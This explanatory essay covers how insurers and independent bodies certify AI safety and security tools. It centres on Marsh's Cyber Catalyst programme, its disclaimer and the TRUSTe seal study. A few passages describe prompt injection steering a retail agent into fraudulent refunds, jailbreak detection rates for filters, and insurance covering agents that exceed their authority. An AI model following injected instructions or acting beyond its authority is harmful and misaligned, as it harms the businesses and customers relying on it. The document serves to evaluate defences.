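# Certification of AI safety and security tools by insurers and independent bodies

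## What does it mean for an outside body to certify a safety tool?

Insurers, testing laboratories, audit firms and public agencies examine products made by other companies and state publicly whether those products reduce risk. They have long done this for fire doors and cars, more recently for computer-security software, and some now do it for artificial intelligence (AI). A certifier, as the term is used here, is any outside body that designates, certifies or rates a product it did not develop. An AI safety tool is a product or service meant to reduce the risk of an AI system, such as a filter on its inputs or outputs, a monitor, a team that attacks the system to find its weak points, or a suite of tests. Certifiers usually add that they guarantee nothing, so it is important to know exactly what they do state.

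### The buyer's problem

A retailer might run a customer-service agent, an AI system that can look up orders and issue refunds through software tools as well as produce text. Someone posing as a customer can type an instruction into the chat, or hide it in an attached document, that leads the agent to refund an order nobody placed. This attack is called prompt injection. Several vendors sell filters that scan incoming messages and block harmful instructions, and each vendor claims that its filter works. If the retailer buys one and sees no bad refunds for a year, that could be because the filter worked or because nobody attacked.

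Woods and Simpson, in *Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products*, give this randomness of losses as one reason companies struggle to judge security products. The vendor has test results and a list of known failures, while the buyer has only marketing material. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how such a gap can affect a market, using the example of second-hand cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer the price of an average car. Owners of the best cars then decide not to sell, which lowers the average quality and leads buyers to offer less. This repeats until mostly "lemons" remain. Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, argued that computer security has many of the same features. A vendor that spends twice as much on a better filter cannot charge more for it if customers cannot see the difference.

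Buyers of security products seem to agree. For Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), a consultant interviewed more than 100 security chiefs, vendors, assessors and regulators, and 90% of them thought that the technology was less effective than it needed to be. One security chief described buying a product as a matter of crossing fingers. (A security vendor, Garrison Technology, paid for the consultant's time, and interviews record opinions, not failure rates.)

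AI filters are also hard to judge. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) ran 33 filters and detectors through the same tests because buyers had "no reliable basis for comparison". One of the few public indexes that also measured speed came from a company that sells such filters, and its own products ranked first in most categories. The tests also showed that a high detection rate can mislead buyers. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's refusals, the detector that caught the most (95.3%) also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests written in a similar style. A retailer that chose it for its detection rate might block many honest customers.

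Vendors can try to close the gap themselves by offering a warranty. *Cyber warranties*, an analysis of 15 warranties, found that they currently shift little risk away from the buyer, though they force vendors to disclose what their products cannot do. About two thirds of Debate Security's interviewees wanted an independent assessment with published results instead.

### What each kind of statement would mean for the filter

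A designation is a yes-or-no endorsement, with no score and no promise that the product will perform. For the filter, it might read, "Our panel considers this product effective against injected instructions." Cyber Catalyst, the programme for cybersecurity products that the insurance broker Marsh announced in 2019, worked this way, according to *Marsh, Insurers Seek to Provide Cybersecurity Guidance through New Partnership* (Boyce, 2019).

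Certification needs a written standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary published for this field by the two main international standards bodies, defines certification as third-party attestation, a statement by an outside body that a product, process, organisation or other object has fulfilled specified requirements. A certificate for a prompt-injection filter would give a version number, a date and a requirement, such as blocking at least 90% of the injection attempts in a named test set while stopping no more than 1% of ordinary messages.

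Whether a tool passes depends largely on who wrote the requirement. Waibl and colleagues tested two products built to detect prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of attempts and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless messages, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%. A standard with a strict limit on false alarms could pass PIGuard and fail Lakera Guard, but one that required 95% detection and set no limit on false alarms would reverse both results. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an attestation also does not, of itself, provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

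A rating is a graded or ranked judgement, such as four stars out of five or third among 33. It gives the buyer more information than a pass does, but a single grade can hide the trade-off that matters most. Waibl and colleagues refused to combine detection, false alarms, delay and cost into one score because a bank and a games company would weigh them differently.

An audit can lead to any of these verdicts. The auditor gathers information about the filter and compares it with requirements fixed in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two parts of this work. Verification checks a claim, such as whether the vendor really retrains the filter every week, while evaluation measures or analyses a property, such as how many attacks the filter stops. A weak filter can pass verification on every claim because the vendor chose which claims to make.

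In accreditation, a higher body approves the certifier or auditor, rather than the filter, as competent, impartial and consistent. Little accreditation exists for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) noted that certifications of competence in AI assurance already existed, but that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors of the leading AI developers, and above it an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

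### The kinds of certifier

Five kinds of organisation could plausibly certify the retailer's filter. They differ in who pays them, what they get to see, and what they lose if they make a mistake. The table shows the usual pattern, though particular schemes depart from it.

| Certifier | Who pays | What it sees | What it loses if it approves a bad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of insurers | The insurers, a broker that convenes them, or applicants through fees | The vendor's application and answers, plus each insurer's claims data | Money, when customers who relied on the filter make claims |
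| Laboratory that insurers own or fund | Insurers, sometimes vendors through test fees | The product on a test bench, perhaps with claims data from its backers | Reputation; its backers pay the claims |
| Independent laboratory | Often the vendor, sometimes subscribers or a grant-giver | The product, and whatever the vendor discloses | Reputation and later business |
| Audit firm | The company under audit | Documents, staff, records, samples of evidence | Reputation, possibly its accreditation or a lawsuit |
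| Public body | Taxpayers, sometimes applicants through fees | Whatever the law or an agreement opens to it | Public trust, seldom money |

The basic case for having insurers certify safety tools is that they have claims data and pay directly when the filter fails. Claims data are an insurer's records of which policyholders suffered losses and how large the losses were. No other certifier in the table starts out with comparable records or pays directly for a failure.

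Insurers fit slightly awkwardly into the ISO/IEC definition of a third party, which must be independent of the product's provider and have no interest in the product as a user. Read plainly, the definition includes an insurer that does not use the filter, but the insurer still gains if its customers install filters that work. This interest mostly aligns with the buyer's. An insurer that had also invested in the vendor would have a different status, because ISO/IEC groups assessment by a product's investors with assessment by its makers.

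Having money at stake does not guarantee that an insurer will look carefully. Debate Security reported a view among its interviewees that insurers wrote many cyber policies without detailed assessment, which was possible because they capped claims so heavily. Insurers also backed vendors' warranties on the basis of marketing material. Testing organisations were only somewhat more thorough. Their budgets were limited, so most checked a product against its vendor's own claims and relied more on questionnaires than on physical inspection, although a few laboratories did deep work. A harsh verdict can also lead to a dispute, as it did between the security company CrowdStrike and the testing firm NSS Labs in 2017.

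Audit firms routinely work under an applicant-pays arrangement, in which the firm being assessed pays the certifier. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, observes that vendors choose their own auditors, that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already hurt the credibility of SOC 2, a common attestation of a service company's internal controls.

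Public bodies avoid most of that pressure and can obtain unusual access. Brundage and colleagues recount that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested AI systems before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Formal schemes with government backing can be slow, though. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for IT product security, takes six months to a year on average, according to a survey the UK government cites, and many firms stayed away because of the cost. The retailer's filter might go through several versions during certification.

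### Why an insurer might care about the filter

An insurer sets a price by estimating how often its customers will make a claim and how much the average claim will cost. It measures frequency per policy-year, which is one policyholder insured for one year. Suppose it covers 1,000 retailers with customer-service agents, and 20 of them make a claim each year, at an average cost of $200,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $200,000, or $4,000 per policy-year, to which the insurer adds its expenses and a margin for profit and bad years. If a filter halved the frequency of claims, the expected loss would fall to $2,000. The insurer would save $2 million a year across its 1,000 customers, enough to fund a lot of testing.

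The insurer also has to consider who buys the policy. Suppose half of the retailers are careful and have one claim per 100 policy-years, while the rest are careless and have three. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone at least $4,000 a year. The careful retailers expect to lose only $2,000 a year, so some drop their cover. The remaining customers are worse on average, so the price rises and more careful retailers leave. Once they have all gone, the price is $6,000 before expenses. Insurers call this adverse selection. It works like the used-car spiral, except that here the customer knows more than the seller.

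A certified filter could help with both problems. The insurer can see whether a customer has one, offer better terms for it, or refuse cover without it. However, a careless retailer can buy the filter for the discount and leave it switched off. The trade body techUK says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that insurers have begun to consider assurance practices when deciding on cover. Hindustan Times reported in *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that insurers often underwrite AI policies by simulating how likely the system is to make errors, which is a kind of audit.

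Adverse selection can affect certificates too. If the certifier's examination does not distinguish good filters from bad ones, the least-known vendors with the weakest filters have the most to gain from applying. Brundage and colleagues see a related danger among AI developers, where cautious companies spend more on safety while less cautious ones spend less and make the same claims.

The arithmetic above assumed that the insurer knew it would get 20 claims a year, but insurers mostly don't know the claim frequency for AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* points out that underwriting depends on predictability, while AI has a limited loss history and keeps changing. *The Market for Silver Bullets* identifies a further difficulty that security has and fire does not, an active attacker who "disdains any statistical boxing". Once a filter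 becomes popular, people study how to get past it, so last year's claim frequency becomes a less reliable guide.

An insurer can also avoid the question by writing an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. Bloomberg Law cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026. An insurer that excludes the agent's mistakes has no financial reason to care which filter the retailer runs. Other insurers are starting to cover agents' mistakes, and an insurer that has to pay for fraudulent refunds has reason to ask about the filter. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that Cowbell has announced for January 2027, which covers agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval.

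### Four things that a certificate can cover

When a vendor tells the retailer that its product is "certified", the retailer should ask what the certifier examined. In AI, it could be any of at least four things.

An outside body may have certified the agent itself or the model inside it. AIUC-1, which a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is one such certification scheme. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because a certificate with a vague scope probably does not cover what they use.

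The outside body may have certified the safety tool itself, here the filter. People confuse the filter with the agent even when they are measuring the filter. Waibl and colleagues note that people reuse well-known tests of whether a language model refuses harmful requests to score filters, although the attack prompts in those tests were often written against one particular model. The score then reflects that model's weaknesses as well as how well the filter works.

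Outside bodies that certify a safety tool often assess the vendor's management process. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an auditor can confirm that a vendor assigns responsibilities, keeps records and reviews risks without testing its filter against an attack. Certification in general tends to focus on management, and IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) associates the word mainly with management standards for quality and the environment. TechInformed reported that in 2026 malware hit LiteLLM, a gateway between companies' software and AI models, whose website described the company as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certified. Even a sound certificate for information-security management would not have established that every release of the software was free of malware.

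The last candidate for certification is the evaluation, the test used to judge any of the other three. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of harmful content and won by a wide margin. Another Mistral model had written the synthetic part of the test, and the researchers suspected that the winning model was picking up on that model's style. After they had an unrelated model paraphrase those samples, the winning model's score dropped to 94%, while no other product's score changed much. A certifier that relied on the first version would have overrated the product, even though nobody had cheated.

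Few schemes check evaluations in this way. The UK government considered certifying assurance processes, such as bias audits or performance tests, but decided that the market was not mature enough. One reason was that a certificate might suggest a consensus on good methods that does not yet exist. That work did not cover the certification of AI products.

A buyer who sees a certificate for one of these four can infer little about the others. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to examine one component in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole system. The retailer could easily make this mistake. Its filter holds a valid certificate for chat messages and its vendor has an orderly management process, but the agent also reads e-mail attachments, which never pass through the filter.

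## How did insurers select cybersecurity products to endorse?

Marsh is a broker that arranges policies between customers and insurers, who pay the claims. Its cyber practice leader, Thomas Reagan, told Boyce that clients kept asking which security products to use and what those products would be worth to their insurer. On 26 March 2019 Marsh launched Cyber Catalyst, in which a panel of insurers would answer both questions by naming the products it considered effective. The programme left unusually full records, including application forms, a contract for applicants and fact sheets on individual products. These records cover most of the steps by which a product won the designation.

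### Who sat on the panel

Eight insurers took part in both rounds: Allianz, AXA XL, AXIS, Beazley, CFC, Munich Re, Sompo International and Zurich North America. In its launch announcement, Marsh (2019) put the global cyber insurance market at $4 billion and said the eight wrote a substantial portion of it. Microsoft advised them on the products during the first round. The second-round application form mentions a panel of subject matter specialists but does not name Microsoft.

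Marsh recruited the applicants, sorted the applications and counted the votes, but consistently said it took no part in the decisions. It still had a stake in the programme's success, because a list that helped its clients negotiate better policies would have been good for its business. Marsh placed more than $930 million a year in cyber and professional liability premiums for over 6,000 clients, according to its *Cyber Catalyst Designated Solutions 2019*.

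### From application to vote

To apply, a vendor needed a product that was already on sale in the United States and in use by companies, and it had to be willing to demonstrate its own expertise and that of its principals. For the second round, Marsh also required the product to be available internationally. Marsh's *Frequently Asked Questions* for vendors limited each company to two products per cycle. The insurers especially wanted products that addressed ransomware, privacy regulation, suppliers, moving systems to the cloud, or social engineering (tricking staff into handing over money or passwords), but vendors could submit products aimed at other risks.

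Applicants filled in an online form. Marsh's *Vendor Application* lists 26 items, from the firm's investors and revenue to case studies and performance figures. Marsh sorted the applications into categories and passed them to the insurers for a quick initial screening. According to Marsh's *Cyber Catalyst Vendor Information Pack*, the insurers reviewed each product and its vendor online and checked how thoroughly the vendor had completed the form. They could also interview applicants at this stage before voting on which products should go forward.

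The large number of applications seems to have been hard to manage. In its sample application for 2020, Marsh explained that the insurers had asked for a way to organise the products after the volume of the first year. Applicants therefore had to say which of the 20 CIS Controls, a list of security measures from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, best described what their product did.

Finalists presented their products to the insurers, in person or by video, and had to answer any requests for further information. In the first round, the presentations included demonstrations. The insurers planned to meet to discuss the final candidates and could call vendors back before deciding. Each insurer then cast its own vote, and a product needed six of the eight votes. The insurers had watched the same presentations and probably discussed them, so their votes should not count as eight separate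 investigations. Marsh described the votes as independent, which is fair if it means that no insurer voted on another's behalf.

The threshold also meant that a product could win the designation even if two of the insurers voted against it, which those insurers' customers might have wanted to know. Marsh's fact sheets on the winners give the threshold, but those for KnowBe4, Virsec and Digital Guardian do not give how many votes each product received.

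Vendors that failed received feedback and could submit a changed product in a later cycle. They could not appeal, because their contract left every decision to the insurers' discretion and waived the vendor's right to challenge it. Reagan told Boyce that Marsh would not name the products that were not selected. This probably made vendors more willing to apply, but buyers could not tell whether the panel had rejected a product or had never seen it.

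### What the six criteria asked for

The insurers used the same six criteria in both rounds. Marsh did not link the form's questions to specific criteria, so the last column gives the closest match.

| Criterion | What the insurers looked for | Closest evidence in the application |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction of cyber risk | Ability to address major risks such as data breaches, business interruption and extortion | The vendor's account of how the product works, how accurate it is and which risks it addresses |
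| Key performance metrics | Ability to measure and report things that make incidents rarer or less costly | The vendor's own figures, such as the time the product takes to detect an intrusion |
| Viability | Successful use by real clients | Case studies and the number of current customers |
| Efficiency | Customers' ability to install and manage the product | Installation steps, and a way to confirm that they succeeded |
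| Flexibility | Usefulness to many kinds of company | The size, industry and location of a typical customer |
| Differentiation | Features that set the product apart from similar ones | The vendor's description of its unique benefits |

Only the risk reduction criterion directly concerns whether a product prevents losses. There is a good case for considering efficiency too, since a product that customers cannot install correctly will protect very few of them. Differentiation is harder to defend, because a product that does an ordinary job reliably might reduce more risk than an original one but do worse on this criterion.

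Some of the insurers' published remarks suggest that ease of use mattered a lot. KnowBe4's platform trains employees to recognise fraudulent e-mails, partly by sending them fake ones. The insurers rated it highest on flexibility, performance, viability and efficiency, rather than on risk reduction. One comment read, "Great product, easy to use, vital for all businesses." Trend Micro, a successful vendor from the second round, reported in *Cyber Insurers Endorse Cloud Security Platform Built by Trend* that the panel had liked its product's integration with other platforms, ease of deployment and ability to shield systems from flaws that their owners had not yet fixed. Other products, including those of Virsec and Digital Guardian, did stand out on risk reduction.

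### Did anyone test the products, and did vendors pay?

The programme documents do not describe a laboratory test of any product by the insurers, Marsh or Microsoft. Most of the evidence was the vendor's own performance figures, marketing material, case studies and presentation. A demonstration can show that a product runs and does roughly what the vendor claims. But it is weak evidence that the product would stop an attacker who had prepared for it, because the vendor chooses what to show.

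Applicants could attach independent studies, and the form had checkboxes for two well-known series of market reports, the Forrester Wave and the Gartner Magic Quadrant. These reports compare vendors within a market rather than count the attacks a product blocks. The form had no question about how many customers had suffered a breach while using the product, though this is close to what an insurer most needs to know.

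Some testing may have happened in private. The contract obliged vendors to cooperate with any reasonable request from the insurers or their technical advisers, which could have included a trial. But Marsh advertised the programme's rigour, quoting Munich Re in its promotional material as calling the process rigorous and denying that it was a "rubber stamp". It would be odd for that material to leave out a laboratory test if there had been one.

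Vendors could apply for free, and the contract ruled out payments between Marsh and the vendor under that agreement. Vendors still had to cover their own costs, which could be substantial for a small company. They had to hold several kinds of insurance, including cyber and professional liability cover of at least $5 million per claim each, and to indemnify Marsh and the insurers against claims over their products.

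It is less clear whether the designation itself cost anything. Successful vendors received it under a further agreement. They must have needed permission to use Marsh's trademarks, because Marsh told them they could mention the designation in their marketing, but the contract for applicants gave them no right to use the trademarks. The terms of the further agreement do not appear to be public, so there may have been a fee at that stage. At least during the evaluation, Marsh and the insurers did not depend on application fees, unlike a certifier under an applicant-pays arrangement.

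### Two rounds, and then silence

Marsh announced the first designations in September 2019. Insurance Journal reported that vendors had submitted more than 150 products and services and that 17 were chosen, or about 11% at most. On 13 January 2021, Marsh (2021) named a second group of 15 from more than 90 submissions, or at most 17%. The applicants may have been better the second time, or the panel may have been more generous. Marsh published the rule of six votes out of eight for the first round, but its page on the second round mentions only that the insurers voted independently.

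Both rates show that the panel rejected most applicants, but not that it picked the right ones, since choosing 17 winners at random would have produced the same rate.

The winners had little in common. In 2019 they included a firewall from Aruba, a security feature built into Hewlett Packard Enterprise's server hardware, KnowBe4's staff training, and a HackerOne service that pays outside researchers to report flaws. The second list included two products from Darktrace and a SecurityScorecard platform that rates the security of other companies, although the panel refused to issue ratings itself. This variety may help explain why there was no common test, since no single test would be fair to both a firewall and a training course. Waibl and colleagues, by contrast, could put AI filters through the same tests.

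The programme was slower than Marsh had hoped. At the launch, Marsh expected to announce the first winners by the end of June 2019, but it announced them in September. It extended the next application deadline from 27 March to 15 May 2020 as the pandemic spread, and announced the results in January 2021 after promising them for September 2020.

In January 2021, Marsh described Cyber Catalyst as heading into its third year, with more than 30 products on its list. After the first round, Marsh had said it expected to open the next one in 2020, but the 2021 announcement gave no date for another round. No third round seems to have taken place. Marsh does not appear to have announced or explained the programme's end, so it is hard to say whether the insurers lost interest, the work became too much, or the designation did too little for the customers and vendors who used it.

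### What a customer could gain

A company that bought a designated product could ask the participating insurers for "enhanced terms and conditions" on its cyber policy, such as broader cover, but was not entitled to them. Marsh addressed premium discounts in its *Frequently Asked Questions* about the programme as a whole, saying that there were no pre-set or pre-agreed benefits. Each customer had to negotiate with each insurer.

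Marsh worked with each insurer on policy wording changes that set out the improvements the insurer might offer to Marsh clients with a designated product. Insurers could also offer better terms to companies that used another broker, and insurers outside the programme could do the same. The programme documents give no example of a customer that obtained better terms, and no figure for what such terms were worth. A company deciding whether to spend $50,000 a year on a designated product therefore could not have subtracted any insurance saving from the price until it had bought the product, or at least begun to negotiate.

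Insurers also expected customers to use the products properly. For each designated product, they worked with the vendor on "implementation principles", which were often very short. The principle for KnowBe4 was that customers should set their training plans to "high awareness". For Virsec's application-protection software, the principle in Marsh's fact sheet, *Cyber Catalyst Designation*, was that customers should install it on all critical applications with the vendor's recommended defaults switched on. The principle in Marsh's *Digital Guardian Data Protection Platform* was that customers should use the product to discover, classify and protect data they considered high risk.

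These principles were among the more useful parts of the programme because they tied the insurance benefit to how a company used the product as well as to its purchase. Some would be easier for an insurer to check than others. An insurer could see a training setting on a screen, but not whether employees paid attention. Digital Guardian's principle depends on which data the customer considers high risk, so a careless company could satisfy it by classifying very little data that way. A similar principle for the retailer's filter might require every message and attachment to pass through it before reaching the agent.

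### Forrester's objection and the insurers' reply

In *Cyber Catalyst Brings Minimal Value To Businesses*, the research firm Forrester dismissed the programme soon after its launch, arguing mainly that buying technology does not by itself make a company more secure. Many organisations already struggle to install their security products properly and keep them running, and a designation does not help with that. Forrester advised companies to buy what suited their own strategy and needs, and expected that they would have shortlisted most of the designated products anyway. It called the programme a promotional campaign for insurers and security vendors, but acknowledged that insurers would gain data on security products, which they lacked. It also advised anyone who already owned a designated product to ask for a discount.

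Before the insurers had designated any products, Forrester complained that Marsh had given no explicit details of the evaluation. Marsh's later implementation principles partly address Forrester's main argument. Forrester also had a commercial interest, since it sells the kind of product review that Marsh invited vendors to attach. CPO Magazine reported that some security experts thought Forrester and Gartner already reviewed plenty of products and that another programme would only cause confusion.

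Marsh agreed with part of this. It wrote in its *Cyber Catalyst 2020 Risk Outlook* (2020) that it did not mean to signal that technology alone was enough, and the insurers reported that badly configured security tools had been a common theme in the losses of 2019. The insurers' case for the programme was that they learn from paying for breaches. AXA XL argued that insurers probably have more first-hand knowledge of which breaches occur and what they cost than anyone except law enforcement and the largest breach-response firms. AXIS added that insurers see many companies' security programmes and get a sense of what works. Marsh compared the programme to the insurance industry's earlier support for seat belts, airbags and sprinklers.

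AXA XL gave the best example. Many of its customers had changed how they made backups in response to ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays. The insurer said that, because of such precautions and work with its specialist response firms, claims that could easily have cost $250,000 cost $15,000 instead. This account comes from the insurer's own promotional document, but it is specific, and a company would be slow to discover this kind of thing from its own history alone.

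AXA XL had learned that a practice reduces losses, but this did not show which of the many competing products supporting that practice works best. To learn that from claims, an insurer would need enough customers using each product, a record of who used what, and a way to account for the possibility that careful companies choose different products from careless ones. Marsh's published account of the selection process does not mention any such comparison. The insurers' experience of claims seems to have influenced the selection through the judgement of the people who read the applications and watched the presentations. They may well have been good judges of which kinds of protection matter, but they had much less evidence to draw on when a vendor said its product was better than competing ones.

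## What does an endorsement without a guarantee tell a buyer?

Marsh attached a one-paragraph disclaimer to Cyber Catalyst and repeated it in the programme's brochures and FAQs. The disclaimer commits the eight insurers to much less than a buyer might guess from the surrounding marketing.

### The disclaimer, clause by clause

Marsh said on its website that the designation was "not a guarantee of performance" and not a certification of protection. The second disclaimer is accurate. The panel's six criteria had no published thresholds, so a buyer could not say that a product had met a written standard.

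The designation reflected the "consensus view" of the participating insurers, but in 2019 a product needed only six of the eight votes, so up to two insurers could have objected. It was also a statement of what insurers believed, so it would still be true if the product later failed, as long as they had believed it. A buyer can therefore conclude only that at least six companies that pay for breaches had a favourable opinion of the product when they voted. This is worth something, because they would be insuring some of the people who relied on it.

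Their opinion was that the product "can be effective in reducing cyber risk". That would be true of a filter that blocks 90% of injected instructions for one retailer and 10% for another, or of one that reduces losses by only 2%. The claim would probably be false only if the product had never worked for anyone, so the buyer learns only that it reduces some risk for some customers under some conditions. On one promotional graphic, Marsh narrowed the claim further to "insurable" cyber risk, which would exclude any harm that insurers do not cover.

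The insurers also expressed no view on the "scope, terms or pricing" of the products. A product that costs $50,000 a year and reduces a company's expected losses by $10,000 a year would be effective, but buying it would leave the company $40,000 a year worse off on average. A buyer can still use the insurers' opinion to judge whether a product reduces risk, but not whether it is good value for money or what the vendor's contract leaves out.

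Under the remaining clauses, the customer alone decides whether to buy, the vendor is not an agent of Marsh or the insurers, and neither Marsh nor the insurers take on any obligation under the vendor's contract, give any warranty or accept any liability for the product. A court might not give these clauses full effect, but they are clearly intended to make the buyer seek compensation from the vendor, or from its own insurer under its own policy, if a designated product fails. A company insured by Beazley could still claim after a breach, but its right to do so would come from its policy rather than the designation.

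Vendors described the designation more generously. In Darktrace's *Antigena Email and Enterprise Immune System Designated Marsh Cyber Catalysts 2020*, an executive thanked the insurers for "certifying Darktrace", a word Marsh had ruled out. IronNet's *Charting the right course to reduce cyber risk* compared the designation to the Energy Star label and told buyers it could guide them to a "high-confidence, low-regret vendor decision". Marsh added to the confusion with its 2020 brochure, *Cyber Catalyst*, which promised organisations "greater clarity and confidence" but also carried the full disclaimer.

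### Seventeen out of 150

Marsh also publicised how few products won, but rejecting nearly nine out of ten applicants does not show that the panel is good at choosing.

This example assumes that 150 products apply and 30 of them are effective. Only the 150 applicants and 17 winners are real figures. The 30 and everything else in the table below are invented, because nobody outside the panel knows the true split between effective and ineffective products. The first panel in the table is skilled but imperfect. The second picks winners at random, so its column shows averages over many draws. The third is swayed by polished presentations, which the vendors of weak products happen to be better at giving.

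| | Skilled panel | Random draw | Panel swayed by polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective products designated | 12 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Ineffective products designated | 5 | 13.6 | 15 |
| Effective products left out | 18 | 26.6 | 28 |
| Share of designated products that are effective | 71% | 20% | 12% |
| Public announcement | 17 of 150 | 17 of 150 | 17 of 150 |

A buyer who picks from the skilled panel's list has a 71% chance of getting an effective product. Picking from the random list gives a 20% chance, the same as picking any applicant without a list, and the third list gives a lower chance than that. All three panels could truthfully issue the same press release, so a buyer can't tell from it which kind of list they have.

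To tell a skilled panel from a random draw, a buyer needs to know how often the panel passes effective products and how often it passes ineffective ones. The skilled panel passes 12 of the 30 effective products (40%) and 5 of the 120 ineffective ones (about 4%). The random draw passes about 11% of each. A designation is evidence of quality only if the first rate is higher than the second, and the acceptance rate combines the two. To estimate them separately, someone would have to find out which products worked, including some the panel rejected. Marsh kept the names of the rejected products private, so no outsider could do this.

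The skilled panel also leaves out 18 effective products, more than it designates. A missing designation is therefore not strong evidence against a product, even before allowing for vendors who never applied.

### Four things a buyer may read into the mark

A buyer who sees a designation might believe that the product works in the laboratory, that it will work as installed at the buyer's company, that it is better than the alternatives, or that the certifier will pay if it fails. Each belief needs different evidence, so a certifier can have good grounds for one without having any for the others.

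Showing that a product works in a laboratory requires testing it against known attacks and counting how many it stops. No such test is on record, so a Cyber Catalyst designation is only indirect evidence that a product works in a laboratory.

Whether the product works as installed depends partly on the customer, which the implementation principles were meant to address, though some of them required very little. For a CrowdStrike service in which testers imitate attackers, Marsh (2019) gave the principle that the customer "has plans to endeavor to remediate" critical findings within three months, a condition a company could meet without fixing anything.

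The programme was even less useful for comparing products. Marsh's 2019 list included both CrowdStrike's Falcon Complete and FireEye Endpoint Security, which protect laptops, servers and other devices on a company's network. A buyer choosing between them could learn from the list only that both had passed.

Here, a buyer could easily believe, wrongly, that the certifier will pay. Marsh's fact sheet *CrowdStrike Falcon Complete* (2019) listed a "breach prevention warranty" of up to $1 million and quoted an insurer praising it. The warranty came from CrowdStrike, but a hurried buyer who saw it in a document about insurers' approval might have thought the insurers backed it.

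### When certified websites were worse

Something close to the case of the panel swayed by polish happened with privacy seals on websites. TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of these seals, which sites such as Microsoft and eBay displayed to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

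He needed a measure of trustworthiness that neither consumers nor TRUSTe had used, and he took it from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems entered a fresh e-mail address into each form they found and counted the messages that came back. They also downloaded the programs on offer, installed each one on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched these results against TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the most popular sites. (He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.)

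Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The seal was therefore weak evidence against a site, since about 95% of the certified sites were trustworthy.

The obvious explanation is adverse selection. A seal can do a lot for a dubious site but little for one with a good reputation. Edelman pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a dubious site can display the same seal users have seen on dozens of legitimate ones. A certifier can prevent this by turning dubious applicants away, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Edelman cited a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. TRUSTe had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded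 that none required a member to change anything.

Another possible explanation is that sites that seek a seal tend to be more complex, and a site with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a static page can. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that had forms or downloads. The certified sites still did worse by a statistically significant margin, but the estimated effect was about half as large as in his simplest comparison, so complexity probably accounts for some of the gap.

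SiteAdvisor also measured things that TRUSTe's privacy seal did not regulate, such as how many e-mails a site sent and whether its downloads contained advertising software. A site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still flood its users with junk mail. Edelman's result is a strong reason to doubt that the seal meant what users thought it meant, but it does not show that TRUSTe misapplied its rules.

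Edelman also expected the seal to get worse over time, because early honest members would give it a reputation that later applicants could exploit. Using TRUSTe's old membership lists, he found that none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. This evidence is weaker because he judged the early members by how they behaved years later.

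A rival seal, BBBOnLine's privacy programme, did better. It required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. Edelman concluded that the seal had some positive value, but with only three failures it is hard to be sure, and neither his overall comparison nor the one limited to complex sites was statistically significant. Still, the seal showed no clear sign of the problem that TRUSTe had.

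TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings. To support its claim that its processes were rigorous, it said that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The required changes are the better evidence, because they suggest that TRUSTe examined the sites. The rejection rate has the same weakness as "17 of 150", since it does not show whether TRUSTe turned away the right applicants.

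The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) eventually brought a case against TRUSTe over its procedures. In November 2014, the agency announced a settlement over charges that TRUSTe had told the public it rechecked every certified company each year, but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also charged TRUSTe with letting clients describe TRUSTe as a non-profit after it had become a for-profit company. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and the final order prohibited it from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015).

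These charges did not require the agency to prove that any certified website was untrustworthy. According to Edelman, TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, much as Marsh's disclaimer rules out any guarantee. But TRUSTe had also made a factual claim about what it did every year, which an outsider could check. Buyers can reasonably give more weight to a certifier's description of its procedure than to its general statements of confidence, because the description is easier to prove false.

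### CrowdStrike and the outage of July 2024

Two vendors with designated products later ran into serious trouble. They are conspicuous cases out of 32 designated products, so they don't indicate how often such products fail, but they let a buyer compare what went wrong with what the insurers had endorsed.

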